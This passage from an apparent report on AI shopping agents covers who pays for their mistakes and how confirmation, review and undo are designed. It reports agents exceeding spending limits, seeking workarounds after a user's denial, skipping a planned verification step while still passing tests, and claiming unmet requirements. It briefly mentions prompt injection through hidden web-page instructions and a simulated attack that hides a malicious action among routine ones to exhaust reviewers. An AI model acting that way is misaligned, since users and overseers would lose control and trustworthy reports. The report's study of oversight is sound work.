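The user's position is much weaker in the original case, where the agent kept to the limit but chose badly. The hotel supplied the room it described. The agent broke no instruction, so the user has to show that the service fell below a reasonable standard, perhaps because a competent booking service would check the distance to the venue before paying for a non-refundable room.

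In the UK, Coyle expects the law to treat many such errors as poor performance under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. She considers the remedies, which are repair, repeat performance or a price reduction, often inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases. The agent could repeat its search, but that would not recover the $540, and a discount on a $20 subscription would cover only a small part of it.

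The user would have a better claim if the provider had presented the agent as neutral while designing it to favour hotels that paid commission. Coyle thinks this could be misrepresentation even without dishonesty. It could also be fraud if the provider knew that the system predictably favoured the provider's own revenue, though she expects such cases to be rare.

Suppose the hotel's website had misled the agent by listing the hotel as "two minutes from the convention centre". A customer can ordinarily cancel a contract they entered because of the other side's false statement, so the user could pursue a claim against the hotel. The hotel can claim the $540 only by treating the agent's acceptance as the user's, so it would be odd if the agent's reliance on the listing did not count as the user's too, though the hotel might object that no human read it.

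If a criminal had misled the agent instead, with a fake booking site or instructions hidden in a web page, the criminal would be liable but probably impossible to find. The user would then bear the loss unless the bank or the provider had to cover it.

In the last version, the agent malfunctions. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The equivalent here would be an agent that books the same room 20 times. Attribution still makes the bookings the user's, so the user initially bears the loss, which is now $10,800. But the user has a decent argument against the hotel, that 20 identical bookings in one name were an obvious mistake, and another against the provider, that no reading of the instruction called for 20 rooms.

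### Does the right to undo errors apply?

In the United States, the user might also rely on section 10(2) of UETA, which lets an individual undo a mistaken order if the other side's system gave them no chance to correct it. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, suggests that this rule covers purchases by AI agents. It advises providers to add confirmation prompts so that users cannot void the transactions.

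That reading works well if the agent belongs to the shop, like the lamp seller's website with no review page.

Section 10(2) fits the hotel case less well because it requires an error by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person", and here the user's own agent made the mistake. The user could reply that the agent's errors are attributed to them, just as its orders are. Even if a court accepted this, the hotel's site had displayed a final page with the address and the refund terms, so the agent had a chance to correct the error and did not.

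The user could argue instead that the software is the provider's agent, since the provider built and runs it, and that the user's mistake was to give it a vague instruction. The missing confirmation would then help the user's case. But a court could easily reject this argument, because the provider is not a party to the booking and it is hard to see why the hotel should lose a sale when another company left out a prompt. The right is therefore more useful where one company supplies both the agent and the goods than where an independent agent buys from an unrelated seller.

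### What courts have decided

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with an extreme mistake in a sale between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with very few offers. B2C2's program then offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, a fallback price that its programmer had set for such conditions and about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software matched these offers with forced purchases charged to other customers' accounts. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

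Quoine argued that the other customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Because no human had taken part in the trades, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until it traded. He had not known of any such mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

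Under the majority's approach, the user with 20 rooms would probably lose, because whoever programmed the hotel's website, perhaps years earlier, knew nothing about this guest. Mance's approach, like UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions, would give the user a real chance. It also seems better suited to automated sales, because a programmer will almost never know about a particular customer's mistake, and a company could otherwise keep money from mistakes that any employee would have spotted.

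The decision is a limited guide to disputes over AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and a human had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin. Nobody chose the hotel across town in that sense. If the agent's side is accused of exploiting a mistake, a court may therefore have no comparable state of mind to examine. The parties were also trading on an exchange, not buying a service as consumers, and the decision does not bind courts outside Singapore.

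In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

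The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, its reasoning would apply almost directly if the hotel's chatbot had told the agent that the room was refundable. It might also support a claim against the provider if the agent had told the user, before a cancellation deadline, that cancelling was free. It does not settle who pays when a user's own agent reads accurate information and chooses badly.

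### Disputing the payment

A user who cannot cancel the booking may still try to get the payment back. In the United States, federal Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what customers lose to unauthorised payments, but they define such payments differently and offer different alternatives. The table also shows the UK rules.

| | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | UK |
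|---|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit. Excluded: payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, until the customer tells the bank to stop them | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The payer did not consent in the way agreed with the payment provider |
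| Most the customer usually loses | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days; otherwise up to $500, or more if they leave it unreported for over 60 days after a statement | $50 | £35, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| Other grounds for a dispute | Bank errors, such as a transfer of the wrong amount | Goods or services the customer did not accept or did not receive as agreed; some claims against the seller | For credit cards, claims for breach or misrepresentation on most purchases costing over £100 and up to £30,000 |

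For debit cards, the exclusion largely determines who bears the loss. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a customer who lends a card to a family member, who then spends more than the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the family member no longer has permission. If the same rule covers AI agents, the user with the $600 limit bears the whole $720 charge.

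It probably makes little difference that the regulation refers to a "person" with access, which software is not. If the agent is only the user's tool, the user made the payment, and if the provider counts as the person making it, the user gave the provider access. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw asks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) whether an agent's purchase of 260 chicken nuggets means that someone has stolen the debit card, and leaves banks to discuss the question with their lawyers. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that neither regulators nor courts had yet tested whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has authorised.

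When fraud is involved, who bears the loss may depend on who sends the money. If a criminal tricks the agent into revealing the card number and then uses it, the user has a good argument that this is ordinary card theft. If the criminal tricks the agent into sending the payment, the bank can argue that the user's own tool made it. Wells Fargo stated in an earlier notice that transfers a customer initiates or authorises are not unauthorised, even if fraud or deceit induced the customer to make them.

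UK policy gives more protection to people whom criminals trick into approving bank transfers, but Coyle doubts how well it covers cases where the criminal deceives an agent. The policy depends on ideas like deception and reasonable care, which describe human behaviour. An agent's payment to a criminal may count as authorised even though the customer exercised no judgement at the time. She warns that payment law and product law might both fail to cover such losses.

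Credit cards give the user more grounds to dispute the charge, particularly in the case of the false listing. The user can argue that the hotel did not supply what it had promised, whether or not the payment was authorised. This argument does not help if the listing was accurate and the agent chose badly. The broad wording of Regulation Z can also help the bank, because a user who gives the agent a card may have given it "apparent" authority to spend more than they intended.

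According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the card networks' rules let the card issuer pass the loss from a successful dispute to the merchant's bank, and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the payment. A hotel that sold an accurately described room could lose the $540 because it has no evidence of what the user told the agent.

A card company can also choose to take on the risk. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

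### What banks now tell customers

American banks have mostly taken the opposite approach. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that customers were giving agents their usernames and passwords, often in breach of their bank's terms. Some banks responded by blocking agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only data through certain services. Bank of America said it would limit access while it worked out who was liable for payments authorised by AI. It also said a human should approve money leaving an account.

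Some companies settle this question in their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that, from 24 November, the bank might treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quoted stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which such transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not review what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if someone has manipulated the agent's inputs.

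This extends a rule that the bank already applied to people. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for all of a human delegate's actions on their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". The comparison is partly fair, since a customer who trusts a careless relative with their account can hardly expect the bank to cover the loss. But a customer can usually judge a relative's character better than they can judge new software, and can sue the relative afterwards.

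Customers must also revoke an agent's access in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo explained that customers can grant and revoke access outside the bank's systems, where it cannot always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

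Other banks have adopted similar terms. JPMorgan Chase's agreement makes customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts responsible for all losses, including those from actions they did not intend. Under Citi's terms, customers bear the losses even if the tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. Colliander notes that Citi's new terms do not apply to the bank's own AI agents. The banks also have a commercial reason to be wary of outside agents, which could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

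Such terms cannot remove the protection of Regulation E, because the underlying statute does not let consumers sign away their rights. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan also both limit their terms to what the law allows. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, the bank will have to refund a consumer regardless of its agreement. The terms matter more for business accounts, which Regulation E does not cover, and for customers who give up their claims because they believe the terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December that the state was examining whether major banks were shifting these losses unfairly.

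### Claims against the provider

A user who brings a claim against the provider will probably first have to overcome their contract with it. Proskauer found that the terms of early agentic devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did. Many also required users to indemnify the developer, meaning they had to cover its costs if someone else brought a claim over their use of the product. Courts would probably look to such terms first, so a user whose agent overspent by $120 could have a good complaint and still recover nothing.

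However, the terms bind the user only if the provider presented them properly, and a court may refuse to enforce a term that is so one-sided that it is unconscionable. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a clause putting all responsibility on the user could be unenforceable for this reason. Coyle notes that UK law also controls unfair terms. Competition may also protect users. Several AI companies began covering their users against some copyright claims in 2023, and Proskauer thinks similar promises could appear for agents.

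Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would therefore block Air Canada's argument in California. But it does not create a new right to compensation. The provider can still dispute that its product caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, point to the user's vague instruction or rely on its terms.

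AB 316 also applies to people who use AI. If Robb's buyer had been hurt because Muse sent them to the wrong house, Robb could not have defended himself merely by saying that the agent acted on its own.

The EU has made it easier to claim for harm from defective software, though not for this kind of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some circumstances, courts can presume the defect or the causal link. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date in December 2026.

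The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, which is the most likely harm from a shopping agent. If a malfunctioning agent deleted a user's family photographs while tidying a folder, the user could claim the cost of recovering them. If it booked 20 hotel rooms, the directive would not cover the $10,800, and the user would have to claim under contract or national law. Coyle points out that the UK has no equivalent for AI, because its strict product liability mostly covers physical goods.

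### Who should pay

One reason to leave the loss with the user is that the user chose to delegate, saves time by doing so, and decides how much freedom the agent has. Often only the user knows what they want, such as whether the hotel has to be close to the venue. If providers had to refund every disappointing booking, users would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some would claim to have wanted something else whenever they disliked the result. The hotel also has as strong a claim to rely on the agent's booking as on a customer's click.

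These are good reasons for holding the user to the contract with the hotel, but they are less persuasive for deciding whether the user or the provider should bear the loss. The user can state a price limit but cannot make the agent obey it, and can hardly anticipate every choice the agent will make. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor whom Colliander quotes from Wired, similarly says that consumers approve goals, not every click.

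The provider can do more to prevent losses. It can see which mistakes recur across thousands of bookings and change the default for everyone, for example by requiring approval before any non-refundable payment. It can also spread the cost. If one booking in 100 went wrong and lost $540, refunding every loss would add $5.40 to the cost of each booking. A provider that had to pay these refunds would add a confirmation step as soon as that was cheaper than paying them, whereas one that can leave the loss with its users has less incentive to do so. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Bill Demchak, the chief executive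 of the bank PNC, also wants developers to pay, though his own bank would benefit.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a way to decide when the provider has fallen short. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but present AI systems do not have intentions as humans do, so companies could avoid liability by having software do an employee's work. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and organisations behind the AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, which do not depend on what the system "meant". Those people and organisations would also have to take reasonable steps to reduce the AI's risks.

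In the hotel case, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful human travel agent would have booked a non-refundable room nine miles from a conference without checking with the client. A careful travel agent probably wouldn't have, so the provider should pay at least part of the $540 even though the AI agent broke no instruction. The provider should almost certainly pay when the AI agent exceeds an explicit limit or books 20 rooms. But if the room had been a mile from the venue and the user had only hoped for a better view, a careful travel agent might have made the same choice, and the loss should stay with the user. This standard is less certain than a fixed rule, and few people will go to court over $540, so it would work best if providers or card companies built it into their refund policies.

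There is a weaker case for making merchants and banks bear the loss. A merchant profits from sales to agents, and it should pay if its listing is false or if it ignores an obvious mistake in an order. A bank can often absorb a fraud loss more easily than a customer can, and it is better able to detect suspicious payments. But it may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer asked for, so it is poorly placed to enforce a customer's $600 limit.

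Making merchants and banks pay for mistakes they cannot detect could also lead them to refuse agents altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants without reliable proof of authorisation to block agents' payments with their existing fraud controls. According to The Korea Daily, Amazon has already blocked purchases through Muse, and United Airlines plans to limit ticket purchases by AI.

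## What to ask, when to ask and what to show

A provider that had to refund its agent's bad bookings would want confirmation steps wherever they prevent more loss than they cause. If the agent asks about everything, people stop reading the prompts. The designer has to decide when the agent should stop and ask, what the screen should show, and whether the user approves single actions, a plan or a result. For some actions, it is better to make mistakes easy to undo than to ask.

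### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule compares what a prompt saves with what it costs. The agent should ask if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the user does not want the action, *L* is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the user would catch the problem if asked, and *c* is the burden of interrupting them. The rule is only an illustration, since nobody knows these values precisely for a real agent.

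Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being unwanted, and an unwanted action would cost the user $100. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision with the conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds, which costs about $0.14 if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of problems early in a session. At that rate, the prompt saves the user $0.34 on average (0.02 × $100 × 0.17), which is more than it costs. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught 5%, and at that rate the prompt saves only $0.10, which is less than it costs. A prompt that is worth showing early in a session can therefore stop being worth showing later, even for the same action.

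Each extra prompt also makes the others less useful. Suppose a task includes five $100 actions and 50 $1 actions, each with a 2% chance of being unwanted. If the agent asks only about the five expensive ones, the prompts save $1.70 and cost $0.70. If it asks about all 55 and the expensive ones come last, the user catches only 5% of the unwanted expensive actions, so those five prompts save $0.50. The other 50 prompts save at most $0.17 in total, and all 55 cost $7.70. Most of the loss is wasted time, but asking about the $1 actions also reduces the savings on the $100 actions by $1.20. A designer who applies the rule to each prompt separately will miss this effect.

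In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Software scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of decisions, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When that number was 25, the safest setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

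An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, with 50 routine actions, this worked 40% of the time when the software asked about most of them and never when it asked about only a quarter.

Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the simulation is not evidence that people tire this way. It does show that if they do, more oversight can reduce safety. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers.

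According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), asking less often helps only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter. People may disagree about which ones those are. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe.

The rule also leaves out the cost of refusing an action that the user would have wanted. A fuller version is

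*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V*

where *r* is the chance that the user refuses a wanted action and *V* is what the refusal costs them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8.3% of harmless requests when they saw the conventional prompt. If each mistaken refusal costs $2 in delay and repeated work, this adds $0.16 to the cost of asking. The total is then $0.30, which nearly cancels the $0.34 that the prompt saves early in a session. Refusing may also achieve less than the user expects, because agents tend to look for another way to reach the goal after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

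People who use agents every day seem to accept a few well-chosen prompts. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of the agent OpenClaw. Users objected when the agent asked them to approve the same step twice, or when they couldn't get to its prompts. One user, for example, ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. Another user, whose agent wrote to strangers on their behalf, had reduced their involvement to one rule, "nothing sends without a human". The formula recommends roughly the same, because a draft is easy to discard but a sent message can embarrass its sender.

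### Spacing checks through a long task

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so it matters when the agent asks as well as how often. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, which is how most agents worked. But checking every step did not appeal either. "I'd rather do it myself," one participant said.

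Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. For each possible gap between two checks, it adds up:

1. the time the user needs to look at the result at the next check;
2. if something is wrong, the time to go through the steps since the last check until the first error;
3. the time the agent needs to redo everything from that error onwards.

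The model weights the time spent on errors by how likely they are, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best schedule. Suppose the agent makes its first error at step 2. It has to redo nine steps if the only check comes after step 10, but only four if there is a check after step 5.

More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success, but only one check, at the end, when the chance was 99%.

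Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited photographs and played a cooking game. The average task took 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was about 29% when the agent erred early and about 2% when it erred in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Still, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

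The results support asking about the user's priorities near the start, as the hotel agent could have done before it sorted the hotels by price. However, the simulated agents succeeded at only 87.5% to 93% of steps, and under the same model a better agent would gain less from intermediate checks.

A more serious limitation is that the model counts only time, which assumes that the agent can redo any step. That holds for filling a shopping cart but not for making a non-refundable payment. For a hotel agent that is right 99% of the time, the model might schedule a single check at the end, after the money has gone. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. A designer could put a fixed check before each payment and use the model to schedule the others.

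Users' preferences are an unreliable guide to where those other checks should go. Participants thought shopping needed little supervision because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it.

### What the screen should show

A well-timed prompt helps little if the user can't tell from it what is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

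Hossain and colleagues' experiment, published in November 2026, measured how much a better screen helps. Besides the conventional prompt and the full log, it tested two other screens, each with its own 20 volunteers, for 960 decisions in all. The *exact-details prompt* added details of the request, such as the exact file and recipient, to the conventional prompt. The *Cumulative Consent Ledger* organised the same facts as the full log around the consequence of the action.

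In the scenario with the auditor, the ledger quoted the user's restriction, "summary totals only", at the top. Below that, it showed the file's history and the exact transfer the agent proposed. Directly above the buttons, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The volunteer could open the underlying events to check this statement. The screen did not label the request a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the statement with the restriction.

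| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger might help a lot or not at all. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved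 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger roughly doubled the time per decision, made the work feel considerably harder, and raised mistaken refusals from 8.3% to 14.2%. On the earlier assumptions of $30 an hour and $2 per mistaken refusal, it costs about $0.26 more per prompt, but people using it catch about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. If 2% of actions are unwanted, the ledger is worth the extra cost once the possible loss from an unwanted action exceeds about $42. The true threshold is probably higher, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see unsafe requests will catch fewer of them.

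The ledger's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. That software records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own account. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. A consequence that it misses does not appear on the screen, and users who have come to trust the summary may not look for it elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

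Even a perfect confirmation screen protects the user only if the agent then does what the screen showed. The executed action can differ from the approved one, so an approval must be valid only for the exact action displayed, much as a bank's payment code is valid only for one amount and payee.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. The participants always saw the usual list of steps and screenshots. Half the time, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

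Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 seconds without it (a medium standardised effect of −0.65). But accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77% (an effect of 0.18). When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it with the checklist, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it (an effect of 0.85). All these estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, and the interval for confidence starts at about zero.

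Unlike the ledger, the checklist gave users a verdict. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to users' false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The two experiments differ too much to settle the matter, but showing users a consequence they can judge seems safer than telling them that everything is fine.

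The list of assumptions was more promising. Participants liked it, and in an earlier version some used it to find errors. On a hotel prompt, it might read: "You asked for a hotel for the conference, under $600. This one is nine miles from the venue. You cannot get the $540 back. I assumed that price matters more to you than location." A user could read this in a few seconds, and it covers both choices that made the booking bad.

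### Approving an action, a plan or a result

The hotel user could approve each action the agent takes, the agent's plan before work starts, or the finished booking. Single actions are the easiest for software to intercept, because each request already passes through the harness. But each action is small, so the user gets many prompts, and each prompt shows little about where the task is heading.

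Plans are closer to what people care about, which may help explain why Claude Code's users reject as many as 39% of them. Plans also come early, when mistakes are easy to correct. But a plan describes things that have not happened yet, and the agent can still carry out a good plan badly. A plan to "find a hotel near the venue and book it" would satisfy the user, but the agent could misread the map and book a hotel too far away.

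*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 248 people. An agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, and some participants could edit its plan, step in while it worked, or both. In the three riskier tasks, every plan had a flaw, and most participants trusted it anyway. Editing helped a little when a plan had combined two payments into one step, which would have led the agent to make only one of them. But edits tended to make perfect plans worse.

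Letting users step in while the agent worked helped most in a travel task where the plan was sound but the agent picked the wrong itinerary. About 22% of those who could step in ended with the right outcome, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about present agents, but the task still shows an error that no review of the plan could have caught.

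Better tools can make plan review more thorough. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, half of whom admitted they had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They then built a tool that displays a coding agent's plan and marks its assumptions, decisions and tests, so that a developer can comment on each one. Sixteen developers used the tool for one task and the ordinary plan feature of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for another.

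Developers took an average of 18.0 minutes to review and revise a plan with the tool and 8.2 minutes without it. They used the time to ask for more tests and to correct what the software should do. Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all the plans and checked whether the code reflected the developers' requests. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests made with the tool and 11 of 18 made without it.

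This suggests that a plan with clear, checkable commitments is more likely to get carried out, though the developers made different requests in the two conditions, so the comparison is loose. One developer, using the ordinary plan feature, asked the agent to compare the finished program with every requirement. The accepted plan included this step, but the agent never did it. Another agent stopped halfway, leaving out the planned web and mobile changes, and still passed all the tests that Felder and colleagues had written for the task. Developers were more willing to let the agent go ahead after using the tool, although they scored no better on a quiz about the plan. This looks like the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found.

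Approving finished results takes only one decision and avoids the gap between plan and execution, because the user judges what the agent actually produced. But the result can hide how the agent got there. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

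People may also check results less carefully as they get used to them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this change could reflect trust that the agents had earned. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which, according to the paper, fits habituation better than earned trust.

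The most useful thing for the hotel user to approve is a result that has not taken effect yet, which here is the completed booking form just before payment. The form shows an actual room, unlike a plan, and the user can still reject it without being charged. Similarly, a programming agent can write and test code in a separate copy, and a person can review the changes before they reach the live system. Asking the user about priorities early would still help, because the agent would be more likely to produce a form worth approving.

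### Undo, delay and staged execution

Undo can make a prompt unnecessary because it reduces the loss, *L*. Suppose reversing a $100 mistake costs the user $5, and there is an 80% chance that they notice it in time. The average loss from a mistake falls to $24 (0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $100). If the chance of a mistake is 2%, a prompt that catches 17% of mistakes would then save only $0.08, less than the $0.14 it costs.

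Not every action can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides an agent's actions into three classes. *Reversible* actions, such as typing text into an unsent draft, can be undone without lasting effects. *Compensatable* actions have lasting effects that a further action can offset, as when an agent sends a wrong notification and then a message cancelling it. *Irreversible* actions, such as deleting an account's archives or settling a payment, can be neither undone nor offset. The paper warns against an undo button that suggests everything can be restored, and proposes marking the effects that cannot be.

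According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the mix of these classes depends on the tools the agent has for a task, so a designer can know it before the task starts. The designer can then decide in advance where the agent has to ask. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any action that nothing can offset, and points out that nobody can unsend an email. An agent could also tell the user how reversible an action is. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps for recovering from an action and displays them before the user approves the action.

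Sometimes the agent can pay extra for a booking that can be undone. In the hotel case, the same room cost $585 with free cancellation and $540 without. If the user is sure to read the receipt in time to cancel, the extra $45 is worth paying once the chance of a wrong room exceeds about 8% ($45 ÷ $585). Asking first would cost only $0.14 of the user's time, so it is much cheaper if the user reads the prompt. Free cancellation is better for someone who approves prompts by reflex but looks up the hotel on a map before packing.

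A *delay* gives the user time to object before the action takes effect. Some email services hold each message for a few seconds after the sender clicks "Send", which is long enough for someone who spots a mistake as they click. A delay that short would be less useful with an agent, because the user may be asleep or in a meeting. Even a ten-minute delay before Muse gave out Matt Robb's address would have protected him only if he had looked at his phone in time. A longer delay protects more people, but a hotel room the agent was meant to book may be gone by morning. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, because a user who does nothing may be happy with the action or may never have seen the message.

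In *staged execution*, the agent does the whole task before any of its effects reach the outside world. In *Cordon* (2026), the agent changes files in a way the system can roll back, while messages and payments wait in a queue. The system then checks the whole batch against the user's intent, the agent's authority and any other rules. If the batch passes, the system keeps the changes and releases the queue; otherwise it discards both. Checking the steps together would help when each one is allowed but they add up to a forbidden result.

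Staging fails when the agent needs a real response from outside before it can continue. An agent arranging a trip may need the hotel's confirmation number to order an airport transfer, and the hotel issues one only for a real booking. The booking must then leave the queue early, and after that the system can only record it or try to offset it.

Offsetting an action is difficult. Database engineers have long handled lengthy transactions by pairing each step with another that reverses its effect, such as a refund for a payment. An agent that does this has to keep track of what it has done, because it may pay twice if it restarts halfway and repeats a step. Few systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remember past tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered included a way to roll back actions.

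An action can also be reversible for the user but not for other people. Robb could have cancelled the sale of his keyboard without losing anything, but the buyer would still have made the trip. If an agent books five hotels and cancels four of them the night before, its user loses nothing, but those four hotels may have turned other guests away.

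## Permission given in advance and automated review

Even a good confirmation prompt takes the user time to read, and people read prompts less carefully as they see more of them. The two main alternatives to asking each time are standing permissions, which leave the decision with the user, and automated review, which gives it to a model or program. The choice between them affects who is responsible for what the agent does.

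### Turning a wish into a rule

Suppose that, after the first booking, the hotel user wants to stop the agent from paying for rooms they can't cancel. They have to express that wish, the system has to turn it into a policy, and something has to enforce the policy when the agent tries to pay. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined these steps in 21 systems that researchers and developers had proposed since 2024.

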